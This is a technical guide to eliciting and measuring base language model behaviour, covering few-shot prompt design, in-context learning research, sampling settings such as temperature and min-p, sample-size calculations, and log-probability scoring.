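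The story may not be why GPT-3 failed to answer f(f(3)) correctly, since two plainer prompts that led it to work through the problem both produced the wrong answer, 27. GPT-3 may have been unable to solve the problem with any of these frames, in which case the story only changed what the failure looked like. A researcher can check by putting the same question into a dull frame, such as a textbook's answer key. If the answer is still wrong, a better story is unlikely to help.

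### One prompt through three revisions

Suppose a researcher is designing tests for monitoring software and wants fifty different causes of failures that nobody noticed at the time. The model is a current base model, such as Prelude 9B. The first draft is a plain request:

```
List ways an automated ordering system in a hospital could fail without anyone noticing.
```

This could be an exam question, with more questions after it. A model that saw instruction data in mid-training may well write a chatbot's bulleted list, and the items will probably be generic, because people who write such lists are speculating. Specific causes appear in documents by people who had to find one, so the first revision is an incident report:

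```
Northfield General Hospital
Incident Review 2019-14: Shortage of surgical gloves
Supply Safety Group, 8 October 2019

1. Summary
```

The exam and the chatbot are now unlikely, and the date helps with the second. But gloves run out for many reasons, and the report could easily describe a strike at the supplier or a flood in the stockroom. The second revision supplies the summary, so that the cause has to be a hidden fault in the system:

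```
1. Summary
From June to August 2019 the automated ordering system bought too few surgical gloves. Its stock display looked normal the whole time. A nurse discovered the shortage on 27 August by counting the boxes.
```

2. Cause
```

Anyone who has read such reports can predict the remaining trouble. The section on the cause may open with a paragraph about whom the group interviewed, or say that the investigation continues. The third revision keeps everything above and starts the section:

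```
2. Cause
The group reproduced the fault on 12 September. The system bought too few gloves because
```

In the document, the group has already reproduced the fault, so it would be odd for the case to remain unsolved, and the unfinished sentence almost has to give a reason. The prompt ends after a complete word, with no trailing space. The researcher can cut off each continuation at the heading for section 3.

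These are predictions about what the model will write, and the researcher can check them by sampling about 20 continuations of each draft and counting the ones that give a usable cause. If the count doesn't rise from one draft to the next, the change addressed a problem the model did not have. With the final prompt, every continuation is about gloves, a display that looked normal and a nurse who counted boxes, so the fifty causes may be variations on a few. Writing five versions with different supplies, and different people who notice, would restore some variety. If most of the causes involve faulty stock counts, the researcher should suspect that the sentence about the display prompted them before drawing any conclusion about the model.

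## Using worked examples in the prompt

Some tasks are easier to show than to describe. A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples of a task, followed by a new case without its answer. It is still a document for the model to continue, usually a list whose last entry is half finished. Suppose a researcher has collected the causes that a base model invented for the glove shortage and now wants the model to sort them:

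```
Causes of stock errors, in no particular order, with the origin of each fault

Cause: A clerk scanned the same box twice.
Origin: person

Cause: An update counted boxes as single gloves.
Origin: software

Cause: The shelf sensor stuck at its last reading.
Origin: equipment

Cause: The order form dropped the last digit of each quantity.
Origin: software

Cause: The barcode printer smudged the labels.
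Origin: equipment

Cause: A manager approved the wrong supplier list.
Origin: person

Cause: The system treated returned boxes as new stock.
Origin:
```

After writing a label, the model will probably invent another cause, because the list looks unfinished. The researcher therefore sets a stop string, such as "Cause:" in this example, and the software ends the run when the model writes it.

### Choosing and arranging the examples

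The examples should resemble the cases the model will handle, because even correct examples can mislead it. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 example sentences correctly labelled as positive or negative. When they rewrote some as negations, such as "I can't say this film is wonderful", and updated the labels to match, accuracy on ordinary sentences fell in every model family, sometimes below the score with no examples. Most of these models were instruction-tuned, so the size of the effect in base models is uncertain.

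Each label should appear at least twice in the prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. When no label in the prompt was repeated, Qwen3-4B-Base answered with one of the labels only 10% of the time, and Llama-3.2-3B did so 67% of the time.

The order of the examples affects accuracy almost as much as the choice of examples. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.0 percentage points when only the order changed and 2.3 when only the examples changed. These effects are much smaller than the swings of tens of points that earlier researchers saw in GPT-3. For classification, choosing the best of 16 to 32 random orders on a set of labelled practice cases gave over 98% of the accuracy of the best order known in hindsight.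 About 250 practice cases were enough. But the best order for one mathematics benchmark was no better than a random order on another, so a researcher without practice cases should run several orders and report the spread.

Models also tend to favour the label of the example nearest the new case. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illegal advertising, reports that the false-positive rate changed significantly depending on whether the last example was illicit or benign, and that grouping examples by label lowered accuracy. The sorting prompt therefore mixes its labels. It also avoids a regular cycle, because the model could continue the pattern without reading the causes.

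Even the separator between examples can matter. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators and changed nothing else. On MMLU, the scores of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters varied by 18 to 29 percentage points. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?". These were all chat models that received the examples inside a user's message, so the numbers may not carry over to base models. A line break was among the best separators, and ordinary documents also use line breaks to separate list items.

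### Do examples teach the task or identify it?

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 called language models "few-shot learners". Reynolds and McDonell objected that the examples often teach nothing and only tell the model which known task to perform. A handful of sentence pairs can't teach anyone French, so GPT-3 must already have known how to translate. To support this, they added examples to two of their French-to-English prompts and measured BLEU again:

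| Prompt and model | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's wording, Babbage | 15.9 | 21.8 | 25.1 |
| OpenAI's wording, Curie | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels, Babbage | 23.5 | 18.0 | 24.1 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels, Curie | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |

Examples helped a good deal with OpenAI's wording, but with the clearer labels, one example lowered the translation score and ten only returned it to its level with no examples. The outputs showed that the single example did harm because GPT-3 treated it as part of a continuing story and carried its subject matter into the translation.

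This is good evidence that examples can make up for an unclear prompt, but it doesn't rule out other effects. OpenAI had reported 38.3 for a model of Curie's presumed size with 64 examples, more than any prompt in the table achieved. Reynolds and McDonell could not run that many, and their reruns of OpenAI's prompts mostly scored below the published figures. Their view is also almost certain to hold up well on translation, because the training data contained so much of it.

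A better test uses a task that the model cannot have seen. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, compared three kinds of examples on 16 classification datasets. The first kind had correct labels. The second had ordinary labels assigned at random, so the examples identified the task but didn't show which label went with which input. The third had arbitrary numbers or symbols in place of the labels, and the prompt didn't name the task, so the model had to learn the pairing from the examples.

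Random labels gave results well above chance, even in a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters, but neither larger models nor more examples improved them much. This is what task location predicts. By contrast, accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with both model size and the number of examples, and with 16 examples the largest GPT-3 model scored as well with them as with correct, ordinary labels. The abilities to locate a task and to learn from examples may interfere with each other. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that they compete during pretraining, and that models with stronger competition did worse at learning from examples.

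Gao and Gao have since traced how a base model learns an arbitrary pairing. Their prompts labelled unpleasant sentences "bar" and pleasant ones "foo", or used other invented labels. About twenty attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, copy each sentence's class to the label that follows it. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety later heads compare its class with the stored ones and copy the labels whose classes match. To check this, Gao and Gao replaced one example's sentence with one of the opposite class and kept its label. In one set of prompts, this cut the odds of the original answer by a factor of about 18. Substituting another sentence of the same class made almost no difference.

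So these models do learn something from the prompt, even at a size that Pan and colleagues had found too small in 2023, but they learn only which label goes with which class. They could already tell a pleasant sentence from an unpleasant one, and the examples had to indicate that this was the distinction to use. This is close to what Reynolds and McDonell meant. Related work compresses the examples into a single "task vector" of activity inside the network. According to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a model can perform the task on new inputs when researchers insert this vector into a prompt without examples.

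Good answers don't show that a model has worked out the rule behind the examples. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) gave four instruction-tuned models 100 or 200 cases, enough to identify a hidden rule uniquely. A rule might require at least two of three attributes to have certain values. The models often predicted new cases accurately but did badly at stating the full rule, usually because they added irrelevant attributes.

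A researcher can repeat Pan and colleagues' comparison on any classification task by running the prompt with correct, shuffled and arbitrary labels. If shuffling the labels makes little difference, the model is mostly using the examples to identify the task, and a clearer title might replace them.

### A Bayesian example

Task location has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that before any examples, the prompt has a 10% chance of belonging to the intended kind of document, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each example is four times likelier to appear in that kind of document than in the alternatives. By Bayes' rule, each example then multiplies the odds by four:

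odds after n examples = (1/9) × 4ⁿ

One example raises the probability from 10% to 31%, two raise it to 64%, and three raise it to 88% (odds of 64 to 9). With the earlier success rates of 90% and 5%, the chance of getting the wanted answer rises from about 14% with no examples to about 80% with three.

The factor of four measures how much better an example fits the intended document than the alternatives. An example that fits both equally well has a factor of 1 and doesn't change the odds, even if it is correct. An example that fits the alternatives better lowers the odds of the intended document. This could explain why one example hurt the labelled translation prompt, since a single French sentence followed by its translation might come from a novel with a bilingual narrator. Ten such pairs in a row are unlikely to come from a novel.

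*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) similarly treats learning from a prompt as inference about the concept behind the text. But the arithmetic assumes that the examples are independent, and examples written by one person tend to be alike. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) models evidence as growing more slowly than context length. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples, three examples would give a probability of only 55%, and reaching 88% would take nine.

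Real models also give different answers when the examples are reordered, which the formula doesn't predict because multiplication gives the same result in any order. The examples don't count equally either. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the first repetition of a label matters far more than the formula allows, because it activates the attention heads that retrieve the answer. More generally, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models mostly violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs from a prompt.

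The 2022 theoretical result behind the Bayesian view concerns an ideal predictor trained on text from a mixture of simple statistical processes. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the result was not proved for arbitrary prompts in natural language. The simple calculation is also limited to kinds of document that the model already knows. To cover the "foo" and "bar" task, it would have to count every possible pairing of labels and classes as a separate kind of document, which would leave almost no difference between locating a task and learning one.

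The example is still useful for designing prompts because it draws attention to which alternatives an example rules out. A second example that rules out the same ones adds little.

### An assistant made from sample conversations

Examples can establish a character as well as a task. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made assistants from Anthropic's base models by putting 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words, before the user's first message. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations and did not try to optimise them. The assistant in these conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate. The model wrote the assistant's next reply, and generation stopped when it produced "Human:", the label for the user's turn.

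None of the conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. The benefit of the prompt grew with model size. The smaller models wrote worse code with it, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code. When contractors compared replies, models prompted with a single conversation won 44% of comparisons against those given the full prompt at 13 billion parameters, and 47% at 52 billion.

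The stop string also affected the measurements. When the models wrote the human's next message, it was typically a cheerful thank-you. This extra text lowered the measured toxicity more than the 14 conversations did, so Askell and colleagues prevented the models from writing it. They also warned that a prompted model imitates an assistant without information about its own abilities, so its replies might imply that it can book a flight.

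*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced URIAL, a method that prompts a base model with just three examples and a set of rules. The sample answers follow a chatbot's style, with a friendly opening, a detailed list and a closing summary. On the paper's own test, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat their chat versions when prompted with URIAL.

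Later comparisons were less favourable. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's replies to a question and a follow-up on a scale up to 10. Some of their results were:

| Model | First reply: URIAL | First reply: tuned | Second reply: URIAL | Second reply: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
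| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The second replies are weak partly because every URIAL example ends after one answer. Adding a follow-up exchange to each example raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-reply score from 5.31 to 6.44, but did little for Mistral-7B. Adding more high-quality examples also helped, but the scores levelled off somewhere between 10 and 30 examples, below those of the tuned models.

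Much of URIAL's apparent success came from its sampling settings, which always chose the most likely token and penalised repetition. With those settings, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Any claim about what examples contribute therefore needs a comparison that uses the same settings and no examples.

Zhao and colleagues also found that sample answers without their questions worked almost as well as complete examples, which suggests that the three examples mainly convey a style. But when they used six examples and moved each answer to the next question, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13. Random labels hurt performance far less in Pan and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a wrong label is still plausible, whereas an answer about something else suggests a document in which nobody answers the question.

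The examples can differ from question to question. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) describes software that searches 9,716 stored prompts for those most similar to the user's and places the closest match last.

All these results come from base models of 2024 or earlier. Newer ones that saw assistant text in mid-training may need fewer examples.

### When the model continues the wrong pattern

The examples in a prompt often share features that their author did not intend. In the sorting prompt, both causes labelled "person" begin with someone's job, and no other cause does. The model might therefore label "A clerk received a false count from the sensor" as "person" too. Adding a few such cases to the test set will reveal the problem, and rewriting one of the examples should fix it. The researcher can also run the prompt with a meaningless cause to see whether it favours one label regardless of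 the input.

The same ability to copy that makes few-shot prompts work can also get a model stuck repeating itself. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest form of this ability, the induction head. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, this attention head makes B more likely when A appears again. Gao and Gao found heads that do something similar with classes instead of exact tokens. They also found about two dozen heads that work against the most recent label, and removing these left the model biased towards that label.

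A base model can fall into repetition even when the researcher gives no examples, because its own sentences become part of the prompt. This happened in an early GPT-3 transcript with an analogy question from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. GPT-3 had to find the pair of words related in the same way as "braggart" and "modesty". The answer is "fledgling" and "experience", because a fledgling lacks experience just as a braggart lacks modesty. The prompt ended with a suggestion to split the problem into steps.

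GPT-3 wrote a sensible plan and defined the words correctly. But it also added the true but useless remark that each pair consisted of two nouns, and it left out how the words in each pair were related. It then rejected the options one by one in nearly identical sentences: wallflower was not the opposite of timidity, embezzler was not the opposite of greed, and fledgling was not the opposite of experience. GPT-3 had just defined a fledgling as inexperienced, but it followed the repeated pattern instead of its own definition. That left "invalid" and "malady" as its final answer.

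With a different opening, GPT-3 chose the right pair, but that pair was the first option, so GPT-3 could accept it before a pattern of rejections had formed. Nobody examined the attention heads in either run, and GPT-3 may have been poor at analogies. A researcher can separate these explanations by having the model judge each option in a separate run from the same starting prompt, so that it has no earlier verdict to copy. If the model then recognises the fledgling, the repetition caused the error.

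## Choosing sampling settings and sample sizes

Sampling settings, like prompts, can make a model repeat itself. Two researchers who use the same model and prompt but different settings may see different behaviour.

### What each setting does

For every token i in its vocabulary, the network computes a score uᵢ, known as a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the temperature T controls how much they differ:

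pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Sampling at temperature T = 1 uses the model's own next-token probabilities. Any other temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose three tokens could come next, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, giving 0.49, 0.0484 and 0.0064. Dividing each by their sum gives the third token about a 1.2% chance. A temperature of 2 takes square roots instead, which raises the third token's chance to about 18% after the same division.

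| Setting | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, nothing else | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 89.9% | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| Temperature 2 | 52.7% | 29.5% | 17.8% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 76.1% | 23.9% | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 76.1% | 23.9% | 0% |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| Min-p, 0.2 | 76.1% | 23.9% | 0% |
| Penalty of 1 on the first token's logit | 46.2% | 39.5% | 14.3% |

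Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and sampling approaches this as the temperature falls to zero. The next three methods truncate the distribution, discarding unlikely tokens and rescaling the rest. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Here the first two reach 0.92, so a p of 0.9 removes the third. Min-p keeps every token with at least a given fraction of the top token's probability. A setting of 0.1 puts the threshold at 0.07, which the third token just passes, while 0.2 raises it to 0.14 and removes that token.

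A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The version in the table subtracts a fixed amount, while others divide the score. Both kinds also penalise words that should recur, such as a character's name. Some software also counts tokens in the prompt, which could penalise the labels that a few-shot prompt is meant to elicit.

The order of temperature and top-p truncation also matters. If the software applies a temperature of 2 first, the top two tokens add up to only 82%, so a top-p of 0.9 keeps all three. If it truncates first, it removes the third token before the temperature can raise its probability, and the other two end up at 64% and 36%.

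### Why temperature 1 is the reference setting

Pretraining trains a model to match the next-token probabilities in its training text. Sampling at temperature 1 with no truncation or penalty draws from the model's own probabilities, so the share of continuations that show a behaviour estimates the probability the model assigns to it. Other settings change what that share measures. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token whether its probability is 51% or 99%, and top-p 0.9 never samples a token with a probability of 8% if the more likely tokens already add up to 90%.

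Small changes also compound over a long text. The chance of drawing the second token at three such steps in a row is 1.1% at temperature 1, but 0.07% at temperature 0.5.

But the reference setting doesn't give the best text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens whose total probability is too high. They generated 5,000 passages with GPT-2 Large, a base model, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token. Human text had a perplexity of 12.4, compared with 22.7 for text sampled at temperature 1 and 13.1 for text sampled with top-p 0.95.

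One bad token can spoil the rest of a passage. If each step has a 0.5% chance of producing nonsense, 63% of 200-token passages will contain some. A writer who wants a good page therefore has reason to exclude the least likely tokens. A company that needs a reliable answer for each user may also lower the temperature, but for a researcher studying the model, the nonsense is part of the result.

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) gives 0.6 to 1.0 as the range of typical default temperatures. Setting the temperature to 1 may not be enough to get the reference distribution, because other sampling settings may also be on by default. For example, llama.cpp, which many people use to run models at home, applies top-k 40, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05 unless the user overrides them.

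### Loops at one end, nonsense at the other

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, which can make the text repeat itself. In the GPT-2 experiment, 73.7% of greedy passages ended in a loop, which Holtzman and colleagues defined as a phrase repeated at least three times. The figure was 0.28% for human text and 0.66% for sampling at temperature 0.9.

Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable, even for most phrases made of random words. Random sampling can break this cycle by drawing an unlikely word, which greedy decoding never does. They suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so human writing regularly includes words to which a model assigns fairly low probability, and the most probable text is not typical of what people write.

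Newer models still loop. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, a reasoning-trained model, after quantizing it to two bits per weight. The model looped in 28.8% of outputs with greedy decoding and 18.0% at temperature 0.6, while accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.0%. But the smaller Qwen3-8B failed at both temperatures, with almost all its outputs looping or reaching the length limit. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) concludes that a higher temperature reduces looping without correcting the learning errors that cause it. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that developers of reasoning models usually recommend temperatures of 0.6 to 1, partly to reduce looping.

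High temperatures cause the opposite problem by making thousands of unsuitable tokens a little more likely. Top-p offers limited protection because it keeps adding tokens until their total probability reaches p. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a science-fiction story written by a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. At one point in the story, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the number of tokens kept by top-p 0.9 from 4 to 51,845, while the number kept by min-p rose from 4 to 8.

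Models differ in how well they tolerate high temperatures. La Rosa tested thirteen post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, using plain sampling. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points and the rest lost at most 10. The six more often ran on until they hit the length limit or stopped without giving an answer, but they did not give more wrong answers. Two models made from the same Llama base lost 38 and 19 points, so post-training affects how much a model loses. La Rosa tested no base models, so a researcher who wants to use one above temperature 1 should first check how it performs there.

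### The dispute over min-p

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p and claimed that it improved both the quality and the variety of text, especially at high temperatures. The paper tested Mistral 7B on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. At temperature 1, the model solved 30.9% with min-p and 27.7% with top-p. At temperature 1.5, it solved 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. Top-p did slightly better at temperature 0.7.

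On GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, min-p scored 26.3% at temperature 2 and top-p scored 6.5%. Guessing would score 25%, so min-p probably kept the answers readable without making the model any better at science. The researchers also had 54 people rate stories for quality and variety, and reported that min-p scored significantly higher than top-p.

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalyzed the data and disagreed. The original paper had left out a third of the raters' scores, those for stories from plain sampling. Its statistical test pooled all the settings, including one with top-p set to 0.1, which is the same as greedy decoding in the three-token example.

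The re-analysis compared min-p with plain sampling and with top-p, for quality and variety at three temperatures, using the settings meant to give more varied text. Five of the twelve comparisons favoured min-p at the usual 5% significance threshold. After a correction for running twelve tests, only one still did, at temperature 3.

Schaeffer and colleagues also used about 6,000 GPU-hours to rerun GSM8K on nine models, in both base and chat versions, with 31 temperatures and up to six settings per method. When every method got the same amount of tuning, min-p was no better than the others. In a rerun with a different prompt format, min-p did better than the others in 2 of 12 models.

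The min-p researchers responded with a new human study. At temperature 2, stories written with min-p 0.05 scored 6.0 out of 10 for quality, against 1.4 for top-p 0.95. At temperature 1, the scores were 7.3 and 7.2. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that min-p does better only under conditions that produce worse text than a lower temperature would.

So the two sides were partly answering different questions. Min-p helps someone who has already chosen a high temperature, but someone free to choose any temperature gains little from it. Later work supports this reading. La Rosa found no clear improvement from any truncation method at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 on six models that tolerate high temperatures well. The largest measured gain was 3.3 points, although the data are consistent with gains of up to 9. On the fragile models, every method helped at a temperature of 1.3. Roush and colleagues,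 who include three of the original min-p researchers, also found that most methods perform about equally at temperature 1. A researcher measuring a base model at that temperature has little reason to use min-p, which would still delete rare tokens.

### How many samples to draw

If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of continuations, the chance of missing it in n independent samples is

(1 − p)ⁿ

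If a behaviour has a 1% probability of appearing in each sample, there is an 82% chance that 20 samples will all miss it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 299 samples, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05. For a behaviour with probability p, the number of samples needed is roughly 3/p.

| True rate | Samples for a 95% chance of one sighting | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
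| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The rate in this formula depends on the sampling settings. Suppose a behaviour begins with the third token in the example and nothing else produces it. A 95% chance of seeing it takes 36 samples at temperature 1, 254 at 0.5, and 16 at 2. With top-p 0.9, no number is enough, because the token is excluded from sampling. Raising the temperature can therefore help a researcher find rare behaviour with fewer samples, provided they then measure how often it happens at temperature 1. When a single token is enough to identify the behaviour, reading its probability directly takes even less compute.

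Repeating a greedy run adds nothing, since it should give the same text each time. If the behaviour depends on a detail of the prompt, 60 samples from each of five versions will reveal more than 299 samples from one.

Seeing an output once also gives only a rough estimate of how often it occurs. One occurrence in 299 samples is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.9%. Estimating a 1% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 samples, and reliably distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 per prompt. The 20 continuations per draft suggested for the hospital prompt are enough to show a jump from 4 usable causes to 16, but a rise from 8 to 10 could easily be chance.

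### Success proves more than failure

Early GPT-3 users argued that a sample can show that a model knows something, but can't show that it doesn't. A model needs the relevant knowledge to write a correct proof or a working program, but it can fail because of an ambiguous prompt, an awkward split into tokens or an unlucky draw. For example, GPT-3's failure to explain the purpose of the list C was just an unlucky draw.

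The argument needs two limits. First, a success counts only if it is unlikely to be luck. One right answer to a four-option question is almost no evidence of ability, and guessing alone would get about 75 of 300 attempts right. Second, the possibility that some untried prompt would work is not evidence that one exists. If it were, no failure could count against a claim about a model's abilities.

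If a behaviour never appears in 299 samples, its rate is probably below 1% for that prompt and those settings. That limit may not be low enough. A behaviour with a rate of 0.01% would not appear in 299 samples 97% of the time, but would appear about 100 times in a million uses.

### Settings to report

Roush and colleagues ran coding agents built on one model at temperature 2 and changed only the truncation method. The agents fixed 62% of a set of software problems with one method and none with another. A report that gave only the model and the temperature would not let anyone repeat either result. A usable record includes:

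- the exact checkpoint and the precision of its weights, with a hash of the model file if possible
- the software that ran the model and its version, since Nguyen and colleagues and Roush and colleagues disagree about the order in which Hugging Face's library applies temperature and truncation
- the full prompt, including line breaks and final spaces, and any special token that the software adds at the start
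- the temperature and every truncation setting, including those switched off, in the order the software applied them
- any repetition penalty, and whether it counted the prompt
- the maximum length, the stop strings and the share of outputs that reached the limit
- the number of samples for each prompt and their random seeds, although seeds may not reproduce the text exactly on a server that handles several requests at once
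- how many outputs the researcher discarded and why, because picking the best ones can change the result as much as any setting.

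## Measuring with token probabilities

Counting samples is a slow way to measure rare behaviour. A researcher would need about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a continuation with a probability of one in a million. But the model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a researcher who can read these probabilities can calculate how likely any chosen continuation is in a single run.

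### The log-probability of a text

By the chain rule, the probability of a whole continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(w₁, …, wₙ | prompt) = log p(w₁ | prompt) + log p(w₂ | prompt, w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

In the textbook example, "all" had a probability of 0.44 and "the" then had 0.77. Their natural logarithms are −0.82 and −0.26, which add up to −1.08, the logarithm of 0.34. A log-probability is never above zero, and more likely texts have values closer to zero. Software adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities because the product of a thousand probabilities is usually too small for a computer to store.

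To score a text, the researcher places it after the prompt, runs the model once over the whole string, and reads the log-probability of the actual token at each position. This involves no sampling, so temperature and top-p have no effect.

Perplexity restates the average log-probability as a number of options:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × log p(w₁, …, wₙ | prompt))

If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one tenth, its perplexity would be 10. The human text in the GPT-2 experiment had a perplexity of 12.4, which corresponds to an average log probability of about −2.5 per token.

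Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way. Suppose two models both give the German title of Einstein's paper a total log probability of −54, but one splits it into 27 tokens and the other into 18. The averages per token are −2 and −3, so the perplexities are 7.4 and 20.1, even though both models assign the title the same probability. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead avoids this problem.

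### Total or average

The total and the average can disagree about which of two answers is better:

| Answer | Token log-probabilities | Total | Probability | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4, −0.6 | −1.0 | 37% | −0.5 | 1.65 |
| B | −0.3, −0.3, −0.6 | −1.2 | 30% | −0.4 | 1.49 |

A scores higher in total, and B scores higher per token. The total is the right measure of which answer the model is more likely to write, but only if the strings are complete. An incomplete string such as "New York" can never have a lower total than a longer string that begins with it, such as "New York City". The researcher should therefore include whatever ends the answer, such as a line break. If the line break scores −1.5 after A and −0.2 after B, the totals become −2.5 and −1.4, and B is the more likely complete answer.

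The average is the right measure when length doesn't matter, for example when comparing how typical a short paragraph and a long one are of a model's training text. The total would nearly always favour the short one, since every extra token lowers it. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) uses averages to compare prompts with responses. On three base models, prompts scored lower than the responses that followed them, as one would expect, since a response has to fit its prompt but nothing limits the prompt's subject.

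However, averaging favors answers padded with predictable tokens. Adding one token with a log-probability of −0.1 to A would raise its average to −0.37, ahead of B, without improving the answer. When the options in a test differ in length, neither rule is clearly correct, and a result that changes with the rule is weak evidence about the model.

Both rules score a particular string, but researchers usually care about its meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all express the same answer. Suppose three wordings of the right answer have probabilities of 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08, and a wrong answer has a single wording with a probability of 0.20. The wrong answer is the most probable string, but the right answer has a higher total probability, 0.35. Nobody can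 list every wording of an answer, so Nakkiran and colleagues sample many responses and have another model group them by meaning.

### Scoring a multiple-choice question

Multiple choice avoids most of the wording problem by reducing each answer to a letter. An example in QSTN's guide gives Qwen3-0.6B-Base four options for what it would most enjoy on a quiet afternoon. When the prompt ended after the options, the model continued with a remark about percentages. When the prompt ended with "Answer: (", which made a letter the natural next token, the model answered A. A separate run without that ending gave probabilities of 65.8% for A (reading a book), 22.7% for B (taking a walk), 5.4% for C (cooking) and 6.1% for D (listening to music).

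The four figures add up to exactly 100%, so the software has probably rescaled them. Rescaling can hide a failed prompt, because the figures would still add up to 100% if the letters had only 2% of the probability between them and the model was about to write something else. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, had this problem with base models, which often had none of the four letters among their 20 most probable tokens. They tried four prompt layouts and compared how much probability the letters received with each. The best one began with instructions to "a highly capable language model", although two of the others were designed to read like natural text. They still had to drop the base version of Gemma 3 27B from the experiment.

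Low figures can also come from looking up the wrong token. In most vocabularies, "B" and " B" (with a leading space) are different tokens. After "Answer:" the model will usually predict the version with the space, so a script that looks up the bare letter returns a tiny probability. If the prompt ends with a space, the model will usually predict the bare letter, and looking up the version with the space gives the low figure. Ending the prompt with an opening parenthesis, as QSTN does, avoids both problems. With any other ending, the researcher should print the 20 most probable tokens and add up the probabilities for every version of each letter.

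Even a correctly measured 65.8% doesn't establish that the model favours books, since it might simply favour A. A check is to run the question four times so that each option appears once under each letter, then average by option. Another is to measure the letters after a meaningless question and compare:

corrected score = log p(letter | question) − log p(letter | meaningless question)

Suppose A has 50% and B has 35% on the real question, but A has 40% and B has 20% on the meaningless one. The real question raised A's probability by a factor of 1.25 and B's by 1.75, so B is the better-supported answer. The correction depends on the choice of meaningless question, so reordering the options is safer when there are only a few.

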